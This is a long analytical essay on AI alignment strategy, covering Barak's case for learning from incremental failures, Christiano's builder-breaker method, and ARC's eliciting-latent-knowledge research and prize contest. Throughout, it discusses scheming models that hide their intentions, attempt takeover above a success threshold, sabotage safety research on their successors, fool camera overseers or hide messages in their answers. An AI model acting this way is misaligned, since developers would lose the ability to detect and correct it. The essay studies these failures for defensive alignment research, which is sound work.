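Barak has defended the fourth premise in most detail. His post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. In their view, lessons from the first period may not hold in the second, when humanity would not survive a mistake to learn from it.

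Barak considers this view too binary. AI capabilities have grown continuously so far, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He therefore expects developers to face a long series of problems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and to have to generalise each time from A₁, …, Aₙ to Aₙ₊₁. He doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after one more short training run.

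Barak also discusses an analogy in which a town tests a man called Bob as its mock dictator and then gives him real power over the country. He replies that there will be many Bobs, with each generation given more responsibility than the last, perhaps starting with the work of an intern and ending with the government of a province. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. He expects any tendency to act covertly to show up in failures of increasing size, well before an AI could kill everyone.

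He is still not confident that things will go well. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins with the claim that AI safety will not be solved on its own. In the discussion of his non-review, he said that current alignment methods won't scale and that developers need new ones. He also accepted that people might explain the warnings away, and said that humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

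One critic answered that even if progress is continuous, people still need to generalise from failures they survive to failures they don't. Another described a model that attempts a takeover only once its chance of success reaches some threshold, as in the calculation above. Developers might try to provoke an early attempt by making the model overestimate its chances by five percentage points. A model with a threshold of 23% would then act when its real chance is 18%, and the developers would probably survive and learn something. A model with a threshold of 99% would act when its real chance is 94%. The developers don't know the threshold, and may be unable to measure the model's estimate of its chances.

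A further objection is that researchers may be unable to study scheming in the more capable models. Suppose models above capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then recognise and study scheming only in models below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The models they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly.

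Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder things to study, but he expected useful results and thought they might show that the problem gets worse with scale. He noted that several companies will be running many copies of their models. Even if every copy judged its chances correctly, developers might catch some of them.

On this last reply, a tendency could become visible even if every model calculates well, but the reply works best if models will take some risk of being caught. Barak's evidence for continuity is mostly about capabilities, whereas the fourth premise is about behaviour. A smooth rise in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour, as it did with the nine generations of models. His case is stronger for models with mixed motives, poor judgement or little patience, since these would probably reveal themselves early. Even a continuous change can happen too fast for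 anyone to respond.

### Feedback across a phase change

Some critics doubt that lessons from the laboratory will last even that long. A sceptic at the AI company Conjecture told Christiano that he expected AI systems to go through phase changes, abrupt shifts in how they work, particularly when they leave the laboratory. For instance, a model with internet access might start keeping notes online, and interpretability tools that examine only its parameters would then miss some of what it knows. Or a model whose supervisors had learned to judge one-day plans might gain the ability to plan years ahead. In both cases, earlier successes would no longer be evidence that the safeguards worked.

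Christiano largely took the experimenters' side, although his own method assumes the worst. He asked why such a change should happen at about the same time as the danger arrives. If models often change how they represent information, researchers can study the earlier changes. If the decisive change happens only once, the critic needs to explain why and when it happens. He also saw no reason why a planning system should learn to look years ahead while the AI system supervising it did not, especially if both were parts of one network trained on the same data.

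He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not want, before it became catastrophic. They might even reproduce an abrupt change in behaviour on a small scale. In one experiment he imagined, a model behaves well until it is capable enough to disable its overseer, then does so without any earlier failed attempts. People would learn of the danger from the experiment, since the model's earlier behaviour would not reveal it.

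Christiano was less confident about deceptive models that behave well in training to serve some later goal. If these turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a somewhat more than 50% chance that researchers could study them in advance in the same way. He advised looking for methods that have no particular reason to break just as failures become catastrophic. A researcher who follows this advice still extrapolates, but first asks what could stop the pattern from holding.

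### Ten steps at 97%

The step-by-step argument relies on all four premises at every step. Its defenders sometimes compare it to mathematical induction, which proves the first case and then proves, for all cases at once, that if one case holds, the next does too. AI developers, however, can only observe the steps they have already taken.

Small risks also build up. If each generation has a 97% chance of being aligned, given that the previous one was, the chance that ten in a row are aligned is

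0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

To reach 90% over ten steps, the developers would need about 98.95% reliability at each one.

The usual reply is that developers can correct errors between steps, just as engineers use what they learn from a bridge collapse to build the next bridge. If developers catch and repair a fraction c of the failures before training the next generation, a step with reliability r fails permanently with probability (1 − r)(1 − c). The table shows the effect over ten steps. In its last two rows, each step is riskier than the one before.

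| Risk of failure at each step | Failures corrected | Chance that all ten steps end well |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 74% |
| 3% | Half | 86% |
| 3% | Nine in ten | 97% |
| Rising from 3% to 12%, one point per step | None | 46% |
| Rising from 3% to 12%, one point per step | Nine in ten | 93% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that the rate of correction can matter more than the reliability of a single step. They also show why it matters whether later steps are harder. Some researchers expect them to be, because progress is exponential, so each model would be further ahead of its predecessor than the last one was. Others reply that whether the gaps grow depends on the units used to measure progress. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has grown linearly, and nobody knows which of the two better reflects how hard a model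 is to supervise.

Defenders have two reasons to expect a high rate of correction. A new model is weaker than its finished predecessor for much of its training, so the predecessor can help shape its values early. In some encouraging experiments, non-experts working with a moderately capable AI supervised a stronger one. Critics reply that people and AI systems do well together because they currently have different strengths, and that people may add much less once AI is better at nearly everything.

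Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave up his AI safety job because he thinks current alignment strategies will be enough. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

The most serious objection to relying on correction is that a misaligned model may prevent it. Even a model that couldn't take over the world itself could do this if developers used it to help design its successor. It could sabotage the safety research and pass on its own aims to a more capable system that might manage a takeover. A failure at the fourth step would then make a failure at the fifth harder to catch, and c could fall towards zero when developers most needed it to be high.

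Defenders answer that an earlier, trusted model would have plenty of time to examine the suspect one. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring that text makes elaborate sabotage much harder. Simple sabotage may still go undetected, since a model needs little written reasoning to reverse the sign of an experimental result.

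## How worst-case research is done: proposing algorithms and telling how they fail

Researchers who assume the worst spend much of their time attacking their own proposals. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He and colleagues later described this as a game in which a "builder" proposes algorithms and a "breaker" tries to defeat them, though one person can play both parts.

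### The moves of the game

The builder starts from an unaligned benchmark, an ordinary way of training a useful system with no safeguard, and proposes a change that should make it safe. The breaker then describes a world in which the new algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned AI or costs too much. This failure story usually needs only the few details that affect whether the training method works, such as how the AI represents what it knows and how people label its training data.

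The builder can challenge the story by asking exactly how the AI fools people and why that earns it a higher score. If the answers reveal a contradiction, the breaker needs a new story. If the story still seems plausible, by the low standard described earlier, the builder must repair or replace the algorithm.

Both players stay vague as long as they can. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole class of algorithms at once. If that doesn't work, the builder fills in more details of the algorithm, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. If nobody can make a story precise, the researchers have trusted their intuitions too far.

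When Christiano runs out of new algorithms, he re-examines the failure stories. Some turn out to be inconsistent. Others depend on something he is willing to rule out, so he adds a new assumption, as he did with strategy-stealing.

The game can end in two ways that Christiano would count as success. In one, he has a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a plausible failure story. Developers should then build it and see how it works. Even at that stage, he expects to have only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, not a proof of safety. He also expects the practical work that follows to be far larger than the theoretical work before it.

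In the other ending, he has a failure story for every algorithm and no ideas for a new one. He then tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment is impossible in some simple case. This would show what makes the problem hard and which extra assumptions any working method would need. He hopes to reach one ending or the other partly because he thinks researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't.

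### Three algorithms and where they break

Christiano's simplest example is training on human feedback. One network learns to predict what cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another network learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the series of actions with the highest predicted rating.

This algorithm fails at the search step. The network that predicts the videos may learn a more accurate model of the world than the raters have, so it can represent ways of gaining influence that no rater would notice. A plan could use that influence to fake what the cameras record, and the faked footage can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about because it doesn't have to obey the limits of the real world. If the best honest plan would be rated 8 out of 10 and the best fake would be rated 10, the search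 returns the fake.

Christiano tests this story by adding detail. Perhaps the developers wanted the AI to design a new computing cluster, and it found a plan that corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance. The plan might change configuration files to open a security hole that no person would recognise, and it might include an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The story becomes stranger with these details but stays coherent, so the algorithm fails.

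An obvious fix is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, people train AI assistants to point out consequences of a plan that the raters missed, and use these assistants to help train stronger ones. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the recursive reward modelling described earlier are related methods. All of them are meant to divide a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check.

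Some knowledge may not divide up like this. Suppose an AI learned how the physical world works by gradient descent on a huge number of videos. Training tried a vast number of possible models of the world before finding one that predicts well. This took far more computation than the finished AI can do when it answers a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the AI to store, so no team of assistants can retrace the search in steps that a person could check.

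If the owners refuse to use a world model they can't check, they fall behind competitors, because such a model also predicts valuable things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a distant computer. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view end up controlling the cameras. The assistants can't warn them, because they can't access the model's information about those computers.

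Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap. As *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains, overseers need access to all the knowledge their models have, or a model may easily deceive them. So instead of letting gradient descent find a model of the world that nobody can read, developers search for an explanation z of the data that a person can understand and use, perhaps with AI help. In symbols, they look for the z with the highest

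score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible the person finds the explanation z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that the person, using z, gives to the outcome yᵢ that followed from situation xᵢ. If the search works, the person gains the knowledge that the AI would otherwise have had, and can use it to work out whether a plan involves hacking the camera.

Christiano's failure story for this algorithm is more exotic. Suppose the best explanation describes the world entirely in terms of atoms. The person can simulate the atoms and read the video off the simulated computer that stores it, without ever learning which atoms make up a robber or a diamond. To find out whether the diamond is safe, they need some further facts, h, that link atoms to diamonds. Adding h to the explanation changes the score by

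score(z, h) − score(z) = log P(h | z) ≤ 0.

Adding h can't raise the score, because it makes the explanation less probable without improving the predictions. If the person gives the correct h a probability of one in a thousand, adding it lowers the score by about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). The search therefore leaves out the facts the person needs.

Christiano dropped this story because it required a computer to simulate a world containing that same computer. No computer can do this atom by atom, because tracking its own atoms would take more computing power than those atoms provide.

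Christiano repaired the story by no longer having the AI reason in terms of atoms. The AI must reason about some parts of the world roughly, in terms of larger things, but these needn't be the things people think in terms of. Its concepts could be finer than ours, or alien to us. The contradiction ruled out only the atom-level reasoning, which the failure didn't depend on. The formula doesn't mention atoms, so h still lowers the score. Christiano concluded that something like this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

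### A predictor and a reporter

All three algorithms fail because the AI knows something about its plan that people can't get it to reveal. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report is about this problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The core of that AI is a network called the predictor. Given the camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, it infers what is happening and uses that to predict the video the camera will show next. Developers add a second output, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The direct translator and the human simulator are two reporters that training might produce.

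"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes the difference between the translator and the simulator exact by assuming that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of quantities with probabilities that show how each depends on others. People in this toy world use a different Bayes net. The predictor might have a separate quantity for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has one quantity for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's quantity to match. The simulator takes only the actions and the video and computes what a person would believe after seeing them.

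The breaker wins only with a clear-cut falsehood, meaning that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The last condition holds, for instance, if the model correctly predicts a faked picture but denies the tampering that produces it. A robber who swaps the diamond for a replica and runs away is a good test case, but one who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether the diamond had gone. This rule avoids disputes in the early rounds about what an AI "really knows".

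The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. The breaker objects that this could produce the simulator instead of the translator, because both give the same answers to all of those questions. In later rounds, the builder tries to improve the labels and then to penalise the simulator directly.

### Better labels

One way to get better labels is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the watcher now gets training cases like this wrong, while the translator gets them right, so training should favour the translator.

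The breaker responds with a better simulator, which imitates a tireless watcher who checks for all hundred weaknesses and therefore catches number 9. This simulator misses a trick only if the predictor has missed it too, and then the translator also gives the wrong answer, so the training cases no longer distinguish the simulator from the translator. After training, the AI finds an attack that relies on physics unknown to people, perhaps a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The watcher sees nothing wrong, so the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

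AI assistants might help people understand such attacks by running experiments, making discoveries and explaining them. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favour, that the assistants are honest and that developers can solve every other problem in training them. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

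Since a competitive method can't cost much more than the unaligned benchmark, the budget could run out while the predictor still knows things people don't. The simulator then imitates the best-informed person the budget can produce, and the AI can fool that person too. The authors accept that a builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they don't see how anyone would show this.

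Next they tried imitative generalisation and met the same obstacle as in Christiano's story about atoms. The explanation that predicts best may not use the concepts "diamond" or "robber". They call this an ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts that the AI and people use to describe the world. They found a mismatch between atoms and objects convenient as an example but unlikely in practice, and worried more about messy concepts that people have no words for.

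They thought the builder could still make progress. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their program and enough computing power to run it, we might match its parts to everyday things much faster than we could have discovered its rules. People might recognise the right translation of an AI's concepts in the same way, but someone would first have to describe how people could tell it was right.

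### Penalties for the simulator

If the training cases can't separate the reporters, developers can also penalise some other feature of them. Training then minimises

(error on the training cases) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The translator and the simulator both have zero error, so training should pick whichever has the lower penalty.

One candidate is to penalise the reporter's complexity, roughly the length of its description. The simulator has to include a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. As the predictor grows, the dictionary may keep getting longer, but the simulator stays the same length because people don't change. As an invented example, suppose the simulator takes 100 pages and the dictionary takes 10 pages for each layer of concepts between the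 predictor's and ours. The translator is 70 pages shorter with three layers, such as molecules, atoms and fields, but 10 pages longer with eleven, so training then favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues admit that physics can't supply an unlimited number of layers, but they think other differences between the AI's concepts and ours could lengthen the dictionary in the same way. Developers who tested this penalty only on small predictors would see it succeed every time. A breaker can find on paper a failure that an argument from present systems could easily miss. But the breaker's story doesn't show how large a predictor would have to be before the penalty failed, or whether any real predictor would reach that size.

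The authors found a penalty on computation time more promising than anything in the earlier rounds. The translator can reuse the predictor's work on what happens in the vault, while the simulator has to work out separately what a person would infer from the video. The breaker replies that the training cases may involve only easy inferences. Simulating a person would then take a modest, fixed amount of computation, and translating from a huge predictor might take longer. The authors couldn't rule out a set of training cases hard enough to give the translator an advantage, so they left the question open.

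They also tried to exploit the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. When asked whether the diamond is there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The simulator can't do so until the predictor has computed that the screen rips, because the rip is what reveals the theft to people. A penalty for relying on results from late in the predictor's computation should therefore favour the translator.

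The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would finish before the translator does. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training cases, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

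### Reasons for working on paper

Besides fearing that methods might stop working soon after AI reached human level, Christiano and colleagues thought the worst-case approach was efficient. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They can use tidy examples such as Bayes nets, since a worst-case method must handle those as well as messy networks. And if a worst-case method exists, aiming for one leaves far fewer candidates to consider. They therefore thought a worst-case method might even be easier to find than one that merely works in practice.

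Working on paper also let them study failures that current models are too weak to show. They worried that developers might urgently need a solution soon after experiments on these failures become easy.

They noticed that people who expect alignment to go well tend to rely on one of two hopes. One is that models trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly. The other is that developers can get by with weaker AI systems whose work people can check, and that those systems will help find something better. A worst-case solution would remove the need for either hope.

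Many machine learning researchers had told the authors that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is too weakly connected to the real risks. The authors shared much of this concern. They answered that counterexamples show them when an idea is wrong, roughly as proofs do for mathematicians and experiments do for scientists. This depends on the players agreeing about who won each round. In 2021 they usually could, because every known strategy failed clearly. The authors thought that if they ever had to argue about whether a model really knew its answer was wrong, they would already have made significant progress.

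### The 2022 prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy and planned to evaluate entries that arrived before 15 February (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem if it dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries.

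The family of proposals with the most winners developed over several rounds. When two worlds look the same on camera, the simulator gives the same answers about both, but the translator's answers can differ. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker responds with a reporter that earns the reward by choosing at random among the worlds that fit the video. The builder then rewards answers only if they help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The breaker responds with a reporter that helps that AI by hiding messages in its choice of words.

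The builder can block this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter can then hide messages in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can easily exclude irrelevant questions about the moon, but the reporter has similar freedom wherever people can't tell what happened, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

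The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave only honourable mentions to proposals that a reporter could defeat by hiding messages in its wording, because it thought reporters could essentially always do this. It gave prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to describe a reporter that hides messages in a consistent but false account of the world. A reporter may not be able to do this efficiently, so the breaker has to make a further pessimistic assumption. The size of that assumption partly decided who got a prize. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

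Another group of winners proposed something close to the step-by-step argument for relying on present systems. Developers train a series of gradually more complex predictors, with a reporter for each. Translating a simple predictor's knowledge should be easy, so the earliest reporter has a good chance of being honest. Developers then penalise each new reporter for differing from the previous one. They hope that updating an honest reporter will always take a smaller change than switching to a simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates.

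ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way to predict the world. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor can follow every cell, or it can follow "gliders", patterns that move across the grid. Suppose it starts with cells, then mixes in predictions based on gliders, giving them a tiny weight that grows during training. The predictor changes smoothly, but the translator needs a whole second dictionary as soon as the gliders have any weight. If this dictionary is longer than a model of a person, the simplest update is to keep translating the cells and simulate a person for everything else. Whether the reporter is honest about a fact then depends on how the predictor happens to represent it. The step-by-step argument relies on gradual progress in capability, which would not prevent this.

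ARC also published counterexamples to several simpler proposals. The first one in the table won a prize despite its counterexample.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little | As a robber gets faster, the simulator's answer flips once the trick is too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that describes a very different world |
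| Train on the judgements of more and more careful evaluators | The reporter may continue the progression until it reaches the truth | It may learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, whom the AI can still fool |
| Train in simulations, where developers know what really happened | The labels are correct even when the tampering is invisible | Sufficiently realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in a simulation may not carry over to the real world |
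| Train many reporters and keep the ones that agree | Honest reporters should give matching answers | Simulators can agree with each other too, and the group may not contain a translator |

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected. There may be only a few basic ways to attack the problem, or entrants may have thought alike because they started from the same report and its list of strategies.

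### What researchers learn from broken proposals

After ARC's contest, nobody had found an unbreakable strategy or shown that the problem was impossible, the two endings Christiano had described. But each counterexample had narrowed the kinds of world in which the remaining strategies would fail.

Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors, as the 2021 report suggests. The simulator would incur this penalty because it reads only the video and the actions, which lets it work with many predictors. The translator relies on particular parts of its predictor having particular meanings, so it produces gibberish when connected to a different one. The breaker's reporter escapes the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and answering nonsensically if it finds any other.

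Memorising the predictor adds little complexity only if the predictor has a short description, but the breaker beat the complexity penalty by assuming that the predictor was very large. To beat both penalties at once, the breaker needs a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe, such as one that models a huge number of atoms using the same few laws. This assumption is much more specific than the one behind either counterexample alone. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on working with many predictors had significant promise in the apparently typical case, where the predictor is much more complex than the reporter.

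At first they thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favoured the translator. After several rounds of this, some of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the simulator, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly, and that finding one would be major progress. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

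Developers can use the results without adopting the worst-case standard. For example, the complexity penalty fails when translating an AI's knowledge is more complex than simulating a person, so developers can study how the difficulty of translation grows with model size. Other researchers have since tested whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. If a method starts to fail in tests, developers already have alternatives with known weaknesses. They can also combine several imperfect penalties, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" predicts that a practical best guess at ELK would use many of the ideas for which it found counterexamples.

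The exercise also shows what other alignment methods have to achieve. Even if debate and recursive reward modelling worked perfectly, people might still be unable to learn everything that a model trained by gradient descent knows. Anyone who relies on these methods needs a reason to think that human understanding can keep up with what models know, or that systems whose work people can check will be capable enough. ARC kept working on ELK but moved towards mathematics, and later described formalising the "presumption of independence" as an open problem central to its approach.

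## The arguments for and against assuming the worst

### How much a quick rejection is worth

In the builder-breaker game, one failure story is enough to reject an algorithm. ARC says this lets it rule out most algorithms without implementing them, so it can consider many ideas quickly. Christiano similarly argues in *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice.

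A reader of the post found this misleading, because a researcher has to deal with every plausible story before accepting an algorithm, and that probably means understanding the algorithm's behaviour after all. The reader also worried that an algorithm might handle every toy case and still fail on a real network. Christiano replied that researchers can work fast until they have an algorithm that is hard to break and handles all the toy cases. He suspected that it would have the right basic shape, but left open how close it would be to a working algorithm.

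The value of speed also depends on how many good methods the test throws away. Suppose it takes one week to judge an idea on paper and 26 weeks to judge one by experiment. If a share q of ideas would pass the worst-case test and a share p would work in practice, researchers need on average 1/q weeks to find a method on paper and 26/p weeks to find one by experiment. Working on paper is faster when

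q/p > 1/26,

so it wins even if only one in twenty of the methods that would work in practice can pass the worst-case test. The times are invented, and the comparison flatters experiments, since a success on a present model doesn't show that the method will work on later ones. But if no method can pass, q is zero and researchers working on paper will never find one, however fast they go.

### Easier to analyse, harder to satisfy

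Worst-case proofs are often easier than average-case proofs because they don't require assumptions about which cases are common. Insertion sort, a simple way to put a list in order, takes the items one at a time and swaps each one backwards past any larger items. A list of n items needs at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, the number needed when it starts in reverse order. For 1,000 items, that is 499,500 swaps. The average is half that, 249,750, if every starting order is equally likely. If most lists are almost sorted to begin with, the average will be far lower, but the worst-case limit still holds.

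Alignment researchers have even less idea which cases are common. Nobody can list the ways a future network might generalise and assign reliable probabilities to them, so worst-case analysis is attractive because it doesn't need those probabilities.

Extreme cases are also easier to think about. Christiano's example from computer science is a graph (a set of points joined by lines) with two dense clusters and only two lines between them. A theorist can see, without drawing the graph, that an algorithm that looks for a link between the clusters by checking random lines will usually miss both. If each cluster has 100 points, all joined to one another, the graph has 9,902 lines, and an algorithm that checks 100 of them at random will miss both links about 98% of the time.

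Christiano thinks theorists usually work like this, starting from a vague hard case that they could make precise if they had to. He admits that his own hard cases will put many theorists off, because they are stories about the world, which nobody can specify completely. Theorists can specify every point and line of a graph, so they have a firmer basis than he does for judging what counts as a hard case. Christiano considers this mostly a difference of degree, because he can be exact about the details that matter. If a story involves a model that reasons by logical deduction, for instance, he can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

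None of this makes the worst-case test easier to pass. Let f(m, w) measure how well method m works if hypothesis w is true. Whatever probabilities a researcher gives to the hypotheses in W,

min f(m, w) ≤ E[f(m, w)],

where the left side is the result under the worst hypothesis and the right side is the average result. A method that does well enough in the worst case therefore does well enough on average, but a method can do well on average and still fail in the worst case. The researcher has an easier calculation to do and fewer acceptable answers to find, possibly none, as with the twelve labelled points.

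Whether there are any answers depends on how much the researcher asks for. Suppose a forecaster has to predict 10,000 yes-or-no events with the help of ten advisers, and an adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses the outcomes. Nobody can guarantee good predictions against this adversary. But if the forecaster follows a randomly chosen adviser each time, favouring those with better records in the right proportions, the expected number of mistakes will exceed the best adviser's by at most

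√(T ln N / 2),

where T is the number of events and N the number of advisers. Here that comes to about 107 extra mistakes, or roughly 1% of the predictions, whatever the adversary does. The guarantee is possible because it promises so little. If all ten advisers are hopeless, the forecaster will be too.

Researchers who assume the worst hope that avoiding egregious misalignment is a similarly modest goal, but nobody has proved anything like the forecaster's guarantee for it.

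### Bets that could fail together

Someone who doubts that researchers will find a worst-case method may still want a few of them to look for one. Jacob Hilton of ARC has said he thinks empirical approaches are more promising overall, but he worries that they could fail together, because they may all rely on related assumptions about AI systems that turn out to be false. Empirical approaches also receive far more effort than worst-case research, arguably more than their share.

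Christiano makes the argument in more detail in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Much current research tries to understand how misalignment arises in training and to adjust the training so that models generalise better. He calls this a promising set of bets, but says that they are "very correlated with one another". Training-gaming, in which a model does whatever training is likely to reward regardless of what the developers intended, threatens all of them.

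Suppose one team trains a model on documents that describe the behaviour the team wants, and another changes the tasks on which its model earns rewards. A training-gaming model would do well in training under either scheme, so both teams would see good results. If very capable models become training-gamers regardless of the details of training, both schemes fail, and so does any other scheme that only changes those details.

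A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose five methods each have a 40% chance of failing. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, there is a 25% chance that some common fact makes all five fail, and otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of failing. Each method still fails 40% of the time, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4.

| Methods available | Chance that every one fails |
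|---|---|
| Five independent methods | 1.0% |
| Five methods that depend on the common fact | 25.02% |
| Six methods that depend on the common fact | 25.005% |
| Five that depend on it, and one unrelated method with a 20% chance of working | 20.0% |

A sixth method of the usual kind, with a 60% chance of working, hardly changes the risk of total failure, whereas an unrelated method with only a 20% chance of working cuts it by a fifth. This is the best argument for funding methods that will probably fail.

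Christiano sees a similar dependence in methods that monitor a model or restrict what it can do. He says that even people who are optimistic about these methods typically expect them to fail once people can't recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out, and have only untrusted AI advice to help them. Better ways to detect misalignment don't solve the problem either, because developers who find it must return to the same methods or slow down, and he expects slowing down to become increasingly difficult.

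The argument holds only if worst-case research depends on different assumptions from other approaches. ARC's current programme also relies on large assumptions, mainly that researchers can find explanations for what neural networks compute. But Christiano claims that its methods would probably work even if training reliably produced training-gamers. He says other approaches rely on generalisation being sensitive to some feature of training that developers can change without losing much performance.

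One reader thought that ARC's work clearly belonged with the attempts to shape generalisation. Christiano agreed that this was a fair description but said the methods work differently. Most researchers train on a loss that measures performance in training situations, then adjust the network's design or the order of its training data and hope that it behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to train directly on a loss that measures behaviour outside those situations, including in situations that nobody can stage in a laboratory. If this is possible, ARC's method doesn't depend on hoping that good behaviour will generalise.

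Another reader doubted that current alignment work was as varied as Christiano had suggested. The reader thought that developers mostly add reward-based training tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that the case for this working on superintelligent systems is very weak. Christiano counts such work among the existing techniques and thinks it is more likely to help. If the reader is right, the case for research unrelated to those techniques becomes stronger.

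Developers could also wait until current methods fail and use the failures to design better ones. Christiano wouldn't bet on learning much that way. He thinks a model that breaks into another company's systems to earn reward could turn into one that attempts a takeover without anything conceptually new happening in between. He also expects the situation to be chaotic when methods fail, with most people focused on immediate threats. AI systems might not help much with conceptual research if they were trained to produce work that merely looks good in the short term.

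*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates the danger of waiting with an inventor who has learned useful lessons from earlier steam-powered pumps but has never heard of brakes, and who dies if the first engine goes wrong. Those who expect a long series of smaller failures, as Barak does, reject the assumption that the first serious mistake is fatal. The story is also a problem for theorists, because an engineer who works on paper can forget the brakes too, and a worst-case method doesn't protect against a hypothesis that its designers left out of W.

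### An algorithm that theorists would have rejected

ARC acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. One well-known algorithm in computer science fails in the worst case but works very well in practice.

George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm in 1947 for linear programming problems, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit with limited labour and materials. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, in as many dimensions as there are products, and at least one of its corners is a best choice. The algorithm starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to neighbouring corners with higher profit until no neighbour is better.

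In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which a standard version of the simplex algorithm visits every corner. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the algorithm makes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 50 variables that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ moves, which would take about 36 years at a million moves a second. On ordinary problems, the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints, so a problem with 50 constraints might need 100 or 150. Businesses had relied on the algorithm for decades and continued to use it, although a policy of rejecting every algorithm with a bad worst case would have ruled it out.

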